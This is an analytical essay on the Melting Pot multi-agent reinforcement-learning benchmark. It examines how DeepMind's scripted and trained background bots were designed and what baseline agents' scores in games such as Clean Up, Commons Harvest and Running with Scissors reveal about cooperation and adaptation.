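An agent can score well against one specialist without observing its opponent. An agent that always collects paper can earn about 0.39 from the rock bot, but it will earn nothing from the paper bot and lose about 0.39 to the scissors bot. DeepMind's exploiters earned between 0.37 and 0.39 when they trained against a single specialist, but 0.00 when the specialist was drawn at random. They had evidently learned which item to collect against a particular specialist, but not how to identify which specialist they were facing.

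The ordinary baselines earned very little against the three specialists. A3C earned between −0.02 and 0.00, and V-MPO between 0.00 and 0.01. OPRE earned 0.07 against the rock bot, 0.03 against the paper bot and 0.05 against the scissors bot. OPRE's scores were only about an eighth of what the exploiters earned, but an agent that always made the same choice could not have scored above zero against all three bots.

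OPRE's design suits this game. During training, it uses the opponent's observations to sort situations into groups and learns a response to each group. When it plays, it has to guess the group from its own observations. In 2019, Vezhnevets and colleagues reported that OPRE generalized to unseen opponents in this game and a five-player variant, while conventional agents did not. But in Melting Pot's eight-player version, which has four focal players and four bots, OPRE earned only 0.00 to 0.01 against the specialists, while the exploiters earned 0.56 to 0.66. Focal players in that version should also avoid one another, because one's gain is the other's loss, which adds nothing to their average.

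The gullible bot was trained to beat specialists. It got no reward for watching its opponent, but it had to watch to win. Beattie and colleagues had earlier trained new agents in much the same way, against frozen opponents with nearly pure strategies, and found that the agents learned the right counter.

A gullible bot can be tricked because it trained with specialists. A specialist that starts collecting rocks normally keeps collecting them, so the bot rarely saw a partner switch. A focal player can exploit this by picking up a rock in the bot's view, waiting while the bot collects papers, and then collecting scissors.

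The rocks picked up for the feint reduce the focal player's reward, because a player can't put an item down again. With five scissors and one rock for show, the focal player holds (2, 1, 6) and earns 0.28 from a bot that holds (1, 6, 1). It would earn 0.19 with two rocks for show, and 0.39 if it could fool the bot without picking up any. It should therefore pick up only as many rocks as it needs to fool the bot.

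The feint is the designers' idea of how to win, and the 2021 results give no sign that any agent learned it. OPRE had the best score against the gullible bot, at 0.02. Even the exploiter earned 0.00, the same as a player who never picked anything up would earn.

Leibo and colleagues trained gullible bots for Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way, on the ordinary reward among specialists. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these bots look for partners they have seen collecting "cooperate" tokens. Four focal players facing four such bots should probably pretend to be defectors so that the bots leave them alone, and then cooperate with one another. Prosocial populations earned only 3.2 to 3.4 in this scenario, while ordinary ones earned 7.4 to 8.2, probably because the bots sought out cooperators.

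Version 2.0 has harder opponents. In a repeated version of the game, one bot always plays whatever would have beaten the focal player's previous choice. The focal player can win every meeting after the first by playing rock, scissors and paper in turn. In another scenario, a third of the opponents change their choice after two meetings. A bot that started with rock switches to scissors, which beats the paper that a sensible focal player has just learned to use. A single pseudo-reward is a clumsy way to make a bot change its behaviour on cue, and for complex behaviour like this DeepMind often uses puppets, which are bots that pursue goals chosen by a hand-written script that can switch them during play.

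The bots that will switch aim to collect only one item before each of the first two meetings, and so do half of the bots that never switch. By Agapiou and colleagues' figures, half of the bots that aim for one item at first will switch, while those that aim for five never do. Weak commitment early on is therefore a partial clue, although Agapiou and colleagues say the overlap prevents a focal player from using it to predict a switch. An observant agent could use this clue, but the baselines were far from able to. They were very close to random play on the Running with Scissors games as a group.

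### Flags and hills

DeepMind used pseudo-rewards in its team games too, partly for a different purpose. In *Capture the Flag*, two teams of four try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Players that act at random hardly ever manage this, so at first the ordinary reward gives them almost nothing to learn from. DeepMind therefore rewarded its bots for the steps that lead to a capture:

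| Event during training | Reward |
|---|---|
| Zapping an opponent | 1 |
| Zapping the opponent who is carrying the flag | 2 |
| Returning the team's own dropped flag by touching it | 3 |
| Picking up the opponents' flag | 5 |
| Capturing the opponents' flag | 25 |
| Losing the team's own flag to a capture | −25 |

The pseudo-reward for a rock bot produces a narrow habit that makes the bot easier to beat in the ordinary game. The rewards in the table, by contrast, are meant to make a bot play well. But because picking up the flag five times earns as much as capturing it once, a team could in principle learn to pick up the flag and lose it repeatedly, and quality control would have to catch this.

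The baseline agents trained without these rewards and lost badly to the bots. Focal teams scored between −12.3 and −14.6 per player, while the exploiters scored −1.8 and −2.6. Training scores could not have revealed this weakness, because the average self-play score in a zero-sum game is always 0.

Agapiou and colleagues published the settings for these pseudo-rewards and suggest using them to get self-play started, which the benchmark's rules allow. But a population trained on the bots' rewards will probably play somewhat like them, so a good score would be weaker evidence that it can cope with unfamiliar co-players.

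In *King of the Hill*, teams fight over the hill, an area in the centre of the map. A team controls the hill when it has painted at least 80 per cent of it in its colour, and every member then earns 1 point per step. DeepMind trained some bots on this reward and others on a replacement called "zap while in control", in which a bot earned a point only when it knocked out an opponent while its team held the hill.

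V-MPO bots trained under this scheme learned spawn camping, a tactic familiar from shooting games. They wait where their opponents re-enter the game and zap them as they appear. This makes sense here because holding the hill no longer earns reward by itself, and bots can reliably find opponents at the spawn point. The tactic also works under the normal rules, since players who can't leave their base can't take the hill.

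A focal team that faces these campers should run straight for the hill, because this forces the campers to return and defend it. A lone focal player that joins a team of campers should go with them and block the opponents' escape routes. If its teammates are bots trained on the ordinary reward, which stay near the hill, it should guard the entrance they have left open.

### Reward, algorithm and company

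DeepMind varied both the reward and the learning algorithm of its King of the Hill bots, so the effects of the two can be compared. The table shows the 2021 returns for focal teams from two populations. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a score close to −1,000 means the bots held the hill for almost the whole episode.

| Bots' learning algorithm | Bots' training reward | A3C focal team | V-MPO focal team |
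|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO | Ordinary | −969.5 | −3.2 |
| V-MPO | Zap while in control | −976.5 | −155.9 |
| A3C | Zap while in control | −895.0 | 627.8 |

For the V-MPO team, the bots' algorithm mattered much more than their reward. Among bots trained to zap while in control, switching from A3C to V-MPO turned the team's clear win into a loss, a difference of nearly 800 points. Among V-MPO bots, changing the reward made a difference of about 150. But the algorithm may mainly have changed how strong the bots were, and a stronger opponent with similar habits makes a scenario harder without making the social situation very different. A new reward can change what the focal players ought to do, as it did with the campers.

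The V-MPO team nearly drew against bots that had learned with the same algorithm and from the same reward, and that were unfamiliar only because they came from a different training run. Those bots were a severe test for A3C agents, but they hardly tested how V-MPO agents cope with unfamiliar behaviour, because a bot's unfamiliarity depends partly on which agent it plays.

Designers can also change a bot's behaviour by changing only its training partners. In *Territory: Rooms*, nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards from the walls they claim. They can destroy walls to invade a neighbour's room, and in the 2021 version a zap removes a player for the rest of the episode. DeepMind wanted aggressive bots for this game, but bots rewarded for zapping might have neglected their territory. It therefore trained the bots on the ordinary reward, alongside other agents that it rewarded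 for zapping. The bots became aggressive but still tried to claim territory.

These bots had the same reward as the focal agents, but the focal agents earned much less when the bots outnumbered them. A3C agents earned 236.3 in training and 186.4 when one bot joined eight of them. A single A3C agent among eight bots earned only 27.3, and no other population did better. An exploiter earned 273.4 in the same position, so a high score was possible.

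Bots of this kind are arguably the most realistic unfamiliar co-players in the suite. When two laboratories train agents on the same game, the agents will often have the same reward but different training histories, as the focal agents and these bots do. A rock specialist is useful for checking one skill at a time, but it is less realistic because few developers would train an agent to play that way.

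### Behaviour that nobody thought of

Specifying a bot starts with a designer's idea of what it should do, which limits what the scenarios can test. The pure strategies in rock, paper, scissors are easy to list, but nobody could list all the ways a stranger might behave in a game with nine neighbours, walls and a zapping beam. The behaviours that designers fail to imagine may cause the most trouble.

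Training can produce tactics the designer did not specify. For example, DeepMind trained the aggressors in Territory to be aggressive, but they learned for themselves when to attack. Spawn camping may be another example. Leibo and colleagues present it as a result of the reward scheme, whereas Agapiou and colleagues write that they used the scheme to create camping bots. If the designers discovered the tactic only after training, the method can go somewhat beyond what they had imagined. They still chose the reward and which bots to keep.

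Leibo and colleagues recommend training each bot with some partners, such as free bots, that are likely to learn to behave like future focal agents. These partners make the test more reliable but do little to widen the range of habits it covers.

The resemblance is also a guess. A free bot trained with A3C on the ordinary reward is a good stand-in for an A3C agent from another training run, but a poorer one for agents whose developers changed the rewards or used a newer algorithm, both of which the benchmark encourages. When such agents take the test, the bots also face co-players that their training did not prepare them for, and a rock bot may no longer behave as its designer intended.

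## Clean Up and bots that react to what others do

Many social situations depend on partners who respond to how others treat them, for instance by helping only people who help. Several Melting Pot games include bots that respond in this way, unlike a rock specialist, which does the same thing whoever it meets. *Clean Up* has the widest range of these responsive bots.

In *Clean Up*, seven players earn 1 point for every apple they eat in an orchard beside a river. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as pollution rises, and stop growing once it passes a certain level. A player can clean away a little pollution, but only within a short distance in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard and eats nothing while it works. Everyone benefits from a clean river, so each player would rather eat while others clean. Players can also zap each other, which removes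 the target from the game for 50 steps.

Economists study such problems with public goods games, in which each participant typically decides how much money to put into a common pot. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) points out that *Clean Up* offers no such single choice. To cooperate, a player has to walk to the river, face the dirt and clean for a while, and the other players see only the part of this that happens near them.

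In the 2021 training runs, all three populations of ordinary learning agents earned 0.0 points per player, which means they let the river get so polluted that no apples grew. The prosocial populations earned 36.9 (A3C), 72.8 (OPRE) and 188.6 (V-MPO). In both versions of the benchmark, only prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than chance.

### Why one pseudo-reward is not enough

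DeepMind wanted a bot that cleans only if other players are cleaning. A pseudo-reward for cleaning would produce a bot that always cleans, and a pseudo-reward for eating would produce one that rarely cleans. The simulator tracks who is cleaning, so a designer could write a conditional reward, such as a point for cleaning while others clean and a penalty for cleaning alone. But the bot would still have to learn to tell from its own small view whether others are cleaning, and it may not see the river at all from the orchard.

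If the bot's training partners nearly always cleaned, it could collect almost the full reward by always cleaning, and would never learn to clean only if others do. If they never cleaned, it would get no practice at joining in. Several such bots training together might all wait for someone else to start.

DeepMind avoids these problems by training a neural network to clean and to eat, and using a few lines of hand-written code to control when it does each. Leibo and colleagues call the combination a puppet.

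### Inside a puppet

A puppet's network starts like a baseline agent's. Convolutional layers process the image, further layers condense the result, and a memory component called an LSTM combines it with earlier observations. The puppet also receives its current goal as a one-hot vector $g$, a list with a 1 in that goal's position and 0 everywhere else. With two goals, "clean" might be (1, 0) and "eat" (0, 1).

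The network converts this vector into an embedding $e(g)$, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. The embedding goes into the LSTM as an extra input, and it also determines how the network blends several policies into one:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} \alpha_z(e)\, \pi_z(a \mid x), \qquad \alpha_z(e) = \frac{\exp(e_z)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

Here $x$ is what the bot has observed, $a$ is a possible action, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the bot takes that action. Each $\pi_z$ is one of the network's component policies, which gives a probability for every action, and $\alpha_z$ is its share of the blend. The second formula, softmax, turns the numbers $e_z$ in the embedding into positive weights $\alpha_z$ that add up to 1.

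Take an invented puppet with three component policies, which use the cleaning action with probabilities 0.8, 0 and 0.1 in some situation. Suppose the embedding for "clean" is (2, 0, 1). Softmax turns it into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the bot cleans with probability 0.56. If the embedding for "eat" is (0, 2, 1), the first two weights change places and the probability falls to 0.10. (In a real puppet, the component policies may also change with the goal, because the LSTM receives the embedding too.)

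Nobody assigns a component to a particular goal. The third component in the example has the same weight under both goals, so it could handle something both require, such as walking around obstacles. The design borrows from Feudal Networks, an earlier architecture in which one part of an agent sets goals for another, but a puppet's goals come from outside the network.

During training, DeepMind switches the goal at random intervals and rewards the bot for following the current one. A bot that kept one goal for a whole episode would get no practice at switching from eating to cleaning. In version 2.0, each goal also has its own value function, which estimates future reward, and its own component for rescaling rewards. Without these, a goal with large rewards could distort learning for one with small rewards.

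For the test, a Python script replaces the random switching with rules of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour". The events come from the simulator's records, which DeepMind also uses for pseudo-rewards, so a script can respond to things that the bot's network can't see. For example, a puppet eating in the orchard can set off for the river because two players it can't see have started cleaning, whereas a focal player has to rely on what it sees.

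### Altruists, free riders and turn-takers

Two goals, "clean" and "eat", are enough to describe every kind of bot in *Clean Up*. The table shows the scenarios in both versions, with thresholds as the scenario descriptions give them:

| Bots | Focal players | Bots in the game | Rule in 2021 | Rule in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 3 | 4 | Clean | Clean |
| Free riders | 4 | 3 | Eat | Eat |
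| Turn-takers, cleaning first | 3 | 4 | Switch every 250 steps | Switch every 200 steps |
| Turn-takers, eating first | 3 | 4 | Switch every 250 steps | Switch every 200 steps |
| One reciprocator | 6 | 1 | Clean if at least 1 other cleans | Clean if at least 2 others clean |
| Two "suspicious" reciprocators | 5 | 2 | Clean if at least 2 others clean | Clean if at least 3 others clean |
| One "suspicious" reciprocator | 6 | 1 | Clean if at least 2 others clean | Clean if at least 3 others clean |
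| Five "suspicious" reciprocators | 2 | 5 | None | Clean if at least 3 others clean |
| One "nice" reciprocator | 6 | 1 | None | Clean for 200 steps, then reciprocate |

Among altruists, the focal players only need to eat apples. Ordinary OPRE and V-MPO agents, which had earned nothing in training, earned 330.6 and 280.5 here, so they could evidently collect apples once other players made them grow. Ordinary A3C agents earned only 91.5. An exploiter earned 722.6, so all the populations had a lot of room to improve even at eating.

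The free-rider scenario tests whether four focal players can succeed alongside three players who eat apples but don't clean. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four focal players clean at once, so that apples grow faster than the free riders can eat them and some are left when the cleaners return. All three prosocial populations scored far below their training levels, with prosocial V-MPO falling from 188.6 to 28.4. The ordinary agents earned nothing, as in training.

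The free-riding bots may not be the only cause of this fall. When copies of a single prosocial V-MPO agent filled all seven slots, they earned only 13.5, which suggests that the population had divided the work among particular agents. If two of the seven did all the cleaning, four independent draws would miss both of them 26 per cent of the time, and none of the four players drawn would then clean, regardless of what the bots did. Leibo and colleagues designed the scenario to expose this kind of brittle arrangement, but a low score could also reflect a failure to cope with free riders.

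The exploiter also earned 0.0 among the free riders. It trained on this scenario, but only for its own reward, and never learned to clean. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within their group would give a better upper bound in games like this.

Two scenarios have the same turn-taking bots and the same number of focal players, and differ only in whether the bots clean or eat first. When the bots clean first, a focal player that settles on a role after watching the opening will conclude that the cleaning is taken care of and keep eating. When they eat first, a focal player that stops cooperating as soon as others seem to shirk will give up just before the bots start cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues add that focal players may waste the opening punishing the bots. In both scenarios, the best response is to clean while the bots eat and eat while they clean.

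The 2021 scores show little sign that anyone did this. With bots that cleaned first, every population and the exploiter earned between 41 and 55 per cent of what they had earned among altruists. A player would get roughly that much by eating the apples that the bots' cleaning produced, since the bots cleaned half the time. With bots that ate first, the range was 30 to 45 per cent, perhaps because the bots' last cleaning turn ran to the end of the episode and left little time to eat the apples it produced.

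The shorter turns in version 2.0 affect this comparison. With turns of 250 steps, a 1,000-step episode contains two cleaning turns whether the bots clean or eat first. With turns of 200 steps, an episode of the same length would contain three if the bots clean first and two if they eat first. A gap between the two scores would then partly reflect how much the bots clean.

### A reciprocator as a state machine

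A reciprocator's script can be written as a machine with two states, "eat" and "clean". Let $n$ be the number of other players cleaning and $k$ the bot's threshold. The bot starts in "eat", moves to "clean" when $n$ reaches $k$, and returns to "eat" when $n$ drops below $k$.

With the two suspicious reciprocators of 2021, $k$ is 2, and each bot counts the other as well as the focal players. Here is how an episode might go if the bots apply the rule strictly:

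| What happens | Focal cleaners | Others cleaning, as each bot counts them | Each bot's state | Total cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The episode starts | 0 | 0 | Eat | 0 |
| A focal player goes to the river | 1 | 1 | Eat | 1 |
| Another joins it | 2 | 2, then 3 | Clean | 4 |
| One of them goes back to eat | 1 | 2 | Clean | 3 |
| The other leaves too | 0 | 1, then 0 | Eat | 0 |
| One returns | 1 | 1 | Eat | 1 |

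Three rows of the table have a single focal cleaner. Both bots help in one of those rows, but not in the other two, because of what happened earlier. Neither bot has any memory, but once both are cleaning, each one's cleaning keeps the other going. Two focal players must clean to start the bots, after which one is enough to keep them cleaning.

The focal players therefore have to plan their handovers. If the last cleaner leaves a moment before its replacement arrives, the bots stop, and the group must send two players back to the river.

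In general, $B$ bots with threshold $k$ start cleaning when at least $k$ focal players clean, and they continue as long as at least $k - B + 1$ focal players do. For the lone suspicious bot of 2021, both numbers are 2. The river usually needs only two cleaners, so with the bot's help there is one more than is efficient. But if a focal player notices the surplus and goes back to the apples, the bot leaves too, and the one remaining cleaner can't keep the river clean. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the group should accept three cleaners. An agent that has learned the sensible rule "leave if more than two are cleaning" will fail here, so to score well, it must notice that this partner is different.

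The scenario with one ordinary reciprocator is much less demanding. In 2021, the bot cleaned whenever at least one other player did, so any population with one reliable cleaner would get its help, even if the agents didn't notice that the bot was reacting. Prosocial V-MPO agents earned 250.5 in this scenario, well above their training score of 188.6. The higher score shows that the bot was useful to them, though they may not have understood its behavior.

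Random play exposes the same weakness. Players choosing random actions earned 0.1 in training but 42.0 beside the two suspicious reciprocators, not far below the 53.5 of the ordinary A3C agents. Random actions include cleaning, so these players probably sometimes triggered the bots.

### Higher thresholds and a scenario that doesn't add up

Agapiou and colleagues raised every threshold by one in version 2.0. The ordinary reciprocator now waits for two other cleaners, as the suspicious reciprocator did in 2021. Bots with the same name therefore provide different tests in the two versions.

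The advice that accompanies the scenarios changed too, and it doesn't quite fit the new thresholds. Agapiou and colleagues write that the group does best when one focal player cleans alongside the ordinary reciprocator. But if that bot strictly required two others to be cleaning, it would stop as soon as only one focal player was still cleaning. They also write that the two suspicious reciprocators can keep apple growth close to its best without any focal help, but each would then see only one other cleaner, and its threshold is three. Both remarks would make sense if a bot kept cleaning for a while after its condition failed, but the scenario descriptions mention no such delay.

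The new scenario with five suspicious reciprocators has a more serious problem. According to its description, at least three focal players must clean once at the start, but the scenario has only two. A delay before the bots stop cleaning wouldn't help them start. The description also says that once the bots have started, they keep one another cleaning and the focal players can eat for the rest of the episode. This part is correct, since each of the five bots would see four others cleaning.

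Everything would fit if the threshold were two, because two focal players could start the bots, which would then need no further help. The description may give the wrong number, or an eating bot may occasionally use its cleaning action and become the third cleaner. The code determines what the bots count, so anyone interpreting a score from this scenario should take the threshold from the code. If the threshold is three, a low score might mean only that the focal players had no dependable way to start the bots.

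The "nice" reciprocator is named after Robert Axelrod's term for prisoner's dilemma strategies that are never the first to defect. It cleans for at least 200 steps whatever the others do, so free riders can benefit from it for a while, but a group that also does some cleaning will benefit more.

### Grim reciprocators

Reciprocators in *Clean Up* always give the group another chance, but the grim reciprocators in *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix* don't. In the 2021 version, one focal player joins seven of these bots. They collect "cooperate" tokens and cooperate with everyone until partners have defected against them twice, then collect "defect" tokens and try to defect in every meeting until the episode ends. In a second scenario, "hair-trigger" bots make this switch after one defection.

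A player using a "grim trigger" strategy never forgives a defection. The strategy usually appears in two-player games, where the player can only retaliate against the one who defected. Melting Pot's grim bots retaliate against everybody. Suppose the visitor defects against one hair-trigger bot. That bot defects against the next bot it meets, which also starts defecting, and both go on to meet others. If every defecting bot meets one that is still cooperating, the number of defecting bots can grow from one to two, then four, then all seven. Bots that never met the visitor are soon defecting against it and against each other.

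Leibo and colleagues say that the best strategy is probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect, because episodes always last 1,000 steps and the bots will have no time left to retaliate. This is sound if the number of meetings is the same whether the visitor starts defecting early or late, because the visitor earns 3 points from each meeting while it cooperates and leaves the 4-point meetings, in which it defects against a cooperator, for last.

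The 2021 scores tell a different story:

| Focal player | Two-strike bots | Hair-trigger bots |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 52.3 | 32.9 |
| OPRE | 46.8 | 30.5 |
| V-MPO | 33.3 | 24.1 |
| Prosocial A3C | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Exploiter | 60.8 | 36.8 |
| Random play | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Ordinary agents, which mostly defect among themselves, earned several times as much as prosocial ones. A rough calculation that ignores the bots' retaliation against each other suggests how. If seven bots each tolerate two defections, a visitor can earn 4 points in each of 14 meetings, or 56 points, before they are all retaliating. If the bots retaliate after one defection, the total is 28. The scores of A3C and the exploiter are close to these totals, as we would expect if they defected from the start and the episode ended before retaliation had much effect on their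 scores.

The rules of the 2021 game also favoured defectors. After a meeting, the player with the smaller reward lost its tokens and left the map for 200 steps, while the other stayed and kept its tokens. A defector that beat a cooperator could therefore go straight on to the next one. When two cooperators met, they tied, and the one hit by the beam had to leave. A score of 8.7 equals the reward from about three cooperative meetings, so the prosocial visitors may have scored low because they had too few meetings as well as because they were too trusting.

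This does not prove that early defection beats patience, because no tested agent is known to have tried the patient strategy. But a high score in this scenario was not evidence that an agent had learned to cooperate. In version 2.0, both players leave the map after a meeting, which removes the defector's head start and should make cooperation more attractive.

How easily the bots were provoked still affected scores. All three ordinary populations earned 28 to 37 per cent less with the hair-trigger bots, while the prosocial scores hardly changed, as expected of agents that rarely provoke anyone. Comparing these two scenarios is more informative than comparing either with the unconditional cooperators, among whom A3C earned only 30.9. Agents would be unlikely to earn less with bots that never retaliate than with bots that do, unless the two kinds of bot also differ in other ways, such as how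 often they seek a meeting.

### What a script gives and takes away

A designer who writes the reaction by hand knows what the bot is supposed to do and can usually work out the best reply. This makes results easier to interpret than those from bots that learned their habits freely. Once a network can clean and eat on command, the designer can also easily create a new scenario by changing only the timetable or threshold. But the script doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the network still has to carry out the goal among unfamiliar players.

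The main limitation is that the bots don't learn. A reciprocator in *Clean Up* treats a player that has cleaned all episode the same as one that arrived a second ago. It can't learn to trust anyone, and a focal player can exploit it with the same trick any number of times. Real partners would start to defect earlier if they found that a visitor always defected just before the end, but the grim bots will cooperate up to the same point in every episode.

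Fixed rules also create patterns that developers can exploit. A population could learn to send the fewest cleaners needed to keep a bot working, or to switch jobs every 200 steps without watching the other players, and some entries in the benchmark's 2023 contest did exploit the *Clean Up* bots. An agent that discovers such a pattern during an episode shows the kind of adaptation the test is meant to measure. If developers built the pattern into the agent beforehand, the same score is little evidence of how it would treat a partner with a different rule.

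Reciprocity can be learned instead of scripted. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained "innovators", which pursue only their own reward, alongside "imitators", which are also motivated to match how sociably the others behave. An imitator judges this either from hand-picked features or with a learned "niceness network". It can therefore respond by degrees, whereas a puppet's script switches between two goals at a threshold.

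Bots like these would be harder to exploit and closer to the partners that agents are likely to meet, but they would also be harder to use in a standard test. If the imitators kept learning during the evaluation, two research groups would soon face different opponents. Freezing them would solve that problem, but the designers would have to run experiments to find out what their bots respond to, because they could no longer work out the right response by reading a script.

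## Commons Harvest and bots for a skill that trained agents lack

A *Clean Up* puppet combines two skills that DeepMind already knew how to train, cleaning and eating. Bots for *Commons Harvest: Partnership* were harder to make. The designers wanted to test whether an agent can trust a partner to guard one side of a shared orchard without stripping it bare, but they knew from preliminary work that the learning algorithms of the time had great difficulty producing such agents. DeepMind therefore used bots that can test for trust without being able to trust, much as a machine that serves tennis balls can test a player's return without being able to play tennis.

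### Why the last apple disappears

In all versions of *Commons Harvest*, players earn 1 point for each apple they eat. An eaten apple can grow back in the same place, with a chance that depends on how many apples remain in the twelve squares within a distance of two.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
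| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Never grows back |

Janssen and colleagues described this mechanism in 2010, and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) adapted it for learning agents. The Melting Pot reports give the same chances for every map, but the *Commons Harvest* documentation for meltingpot-pz, an independent port, lists 0.0025 instead of 0.001 for the open map.

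Suppose four apples grow in a square, with no others nearby. If a lone player eats one, the other three are all close enough to help it grow back, which takes 40 steps on average. A player that leaves three apples until the very end would get about 29 apples from the patch in 1,000 steps. Eating all four immediately would yield only four, because an empty patch never grows back.

A lone player loses nothing by sparing the last apple, because it can eat the apple just before the episode ends. When there are other players, one of them may eat it first, so each has a reason to take it now. The result is a tragedy of the commons, in which players making individually sensible choices destroy a resource that could have fed the group throughout the episode.

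### One entrance or two

The three maps differ in how easily players can keep others away from the apples. In *Open*, the apples grow in a field that anyone can enter. In *Closed*, they grow in rooms with one entrance each, where a player inside can zap anyone who comes down the corridor. A player who can defend a room has the same reason to spare its apples as a player alone would. In *Partnership*, each room has two entrances, so defending it takes two players, and each must also trust the other not to overharvest.

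These are some of the returns from the 2021 training runs:

| Map | A3C | V-MPO | Prosocial A3C | Prosocial V-MPO | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16.1 | 16.3 | 51.2 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Closed | 50.6 | 99.4 | 16.8 | 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Partnership | 19.5 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 45.3 | 0.2 |

In the open field, ordinary agents earned about half as much as players that moved at random, presumably because random players eat too slowly to wipe out the patches. The ordinary agents did much better in rooms with one entrance, but lost most of that gain when the rooms had two. The maps have different layouts, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they fit the designers' expectation that these agents could defend a room alone and would struggle to defend one together.

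*Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the related game Harvest. Agents first explore, then strip the field of apples, and finally learn to remove one another with a beam so that fewer players share the regrowing apples. The apples last because of "the exclusion of competing agents", and no agent has learned voluntary restraint.

### How an invisible line makes a good partner

DeepMind already knew that agents in a room with one entrance learn to guard it and harvest sustainably. If a wall ran down the middle of a *Partnership* room, each half would have one entrance.

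Leibo and colleagues therefore placed invisible tiles along the vertical midline of each room and gave the bots a negative reward for crossing them. The bots came to treat the tiles almost like a wall, so each had one entrance to guard and one side to harvest. Each bot learned to spare apples because it could count on eating them later, as long as its training partners also stayed on their own side.

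The bots keep this habit during the test, when the penalty no longer applies. A focal player that shares a room with one of these "good partners" sees it guard one entrance and leave the apples on the other side alone, much as a partner that understood the arrangement would. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the bot has no general understanding of trust. It may well guard its entrance whether or not anyone is guarding the other.

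This method works only if designers know what a good partner should do and can reduce that partner's share of the work to something agents can already learn. *Partnership* suits it because two players can divide the work by dividing the room. It is hard to see how placing tiles could create a bot that can repair a partnership after a quarrel.

### Pacifists and zappers

Other scenarios needed bots that harvest unsustainably. In version 2.0, *Open* has two such scenarios, each with five focal players and two of these bots. In one of them the bots are pacifists, which learned never to zap because they received a negative reward during training every time they chose the zapping action. They learned to overharvest without any special reward, as self-interested agents usually do on this map.

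In the other scenario, the bots are quick to zap anyone nearby and good at dodging. Agapiou and colleagues made them in the same way as the aggressors in *Territory: Rooms*, by giving them the ordinary reward and training them alongside bots that were rewarded for zapping. A penalty or bonus for the zapping action alone would not have taught them this behavior.

In both scenarios, the focal players should harvest sustainably and zap any bots that come too close to a patch. The scenarios differ only in the bots' ability to fight back and escape, so a population that does well against pacifists and badly against zappers probably knows how to conserve apples but not how to defend them.

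In the 2021 version of *Open*, replacing two of the sixteen players with zapping bots cut the return of the prosocial V-MPO population from 65.7 to 24.5, and replacing six cut it to 13.4. Two bots also cut the return of random players from 30.0 to 10.1. The return of ordinary agents stayed at about 16 with or without the bots, because these agents were already stripping the field.

Later agents have done better on this map. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports an average normalized return of 1.63 for its method in the version 2.0 scenarios, well above every method it was compared with. The five focal players were copies of one agent, the best of ten training runs, so each played with two unfamiliar co-players and four that behaved as it did.

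### From four good partners to twelve

The 2021 version of *Partnership* has three scenarios that use the same kind of good partner, with four, eight and twelve bots. If a focal player shared its room with a random one of the other fifteen players, the chance that its partner was a bot would be 27, 53 and 80 per cent respectively. Focal players can mostly team up with one another when there are four bots, but have to rely much more on strangers when there are twelve.

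| Population | 12 focal players, 4 good partners | 8 focal players, 8 good partners | 4 focal players, 12 good partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 19.0 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| V-MPO | 24.6 | 28.3 | 35.1 |
| Prosocial A3C | 8.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 25.6 | 12.5 | 4.6 |

As the bots became more numerous, the prosocial populations did worse, A3C hardly changed, and V-MPO improved, ending well above its training score of 21.1. This suggests that needing to cooperate with strangers was not the main difficulty, since that would likely have made every population do worse.

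Bots that are good partners also compete with focal players for places. Only players that reach a room early can form a partnership there, and a bot that guards its entrance well will keep focal players out. Twelve good partners may have shut out the focal players by occupying most of the places.

A scenario that replaces the twelve good partners with twelve bots that zap frequently and overharvest supports this explanation. Leibo and colleagues expected the four focal players to be unlikely to form a partnership there, and recommended eating as fast as possible. Yet A3C earned 71.6 among these bots, V-MPO 102.4 and prosocial V-MPO 52.6, all far more than they earned among good partners. The bots may have kept zapping one another out of the game, leaving more apples for the focal players. Whatever the reason, a low score among twelve good partners doesn't show that an agent couldn't trust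 them, since it may never have got into a room with one.

Version 2.0 reduces this problem by starting two of its seven players inside the apple-growing area. In one scenario, a single focal player joins six good partners and has to work with a bot it has never met. In another, five focal players join two good partners, but both players who start inside are focal. They can succeed by trusting each other, and Agapiou and colleagues note that they do better if they keep the good partners out. A high score in the second scenario is therefore no evidence that the agents can trust strangers, even though it uses the same bots.

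Prosocial agents performed best on both *Open* and *Partnership* in version 2.0. The smaller groups and new starting positions make it impossible to say how much of the change from 2021 is due to the agents themselves.

### What a focal agent can prove

The case for these bots is that a focal agent can respond only to what its partner does. If a bot behaves just as a trustworthy partner would, the focal agent has to do the same things to work with either, whether or not the bot understands what it is doing.

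This is a good argument for a narrow conclusion. If a focal agent shares a room with a good partner, guards one entrance, leaves the other to the bot and spares apples that the bot could eat, it has shown that it can cooperate with at least one kind of stranger when their interests coincide. Leibo and colleagues claim little more than this, describing the skill as a limited form of trust, "born of mutual self interest".

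But the agent doesn't need to understand trust any better than the bot does. Two good partners in the same room would guard both entrances and harvest sustainably just by keeping to their own sides. Since the benchmark allows developers to change rewards during training, they could even use the same invisible tiles to train a focal population, which might then do very well in the scenario without learning anything about partners.

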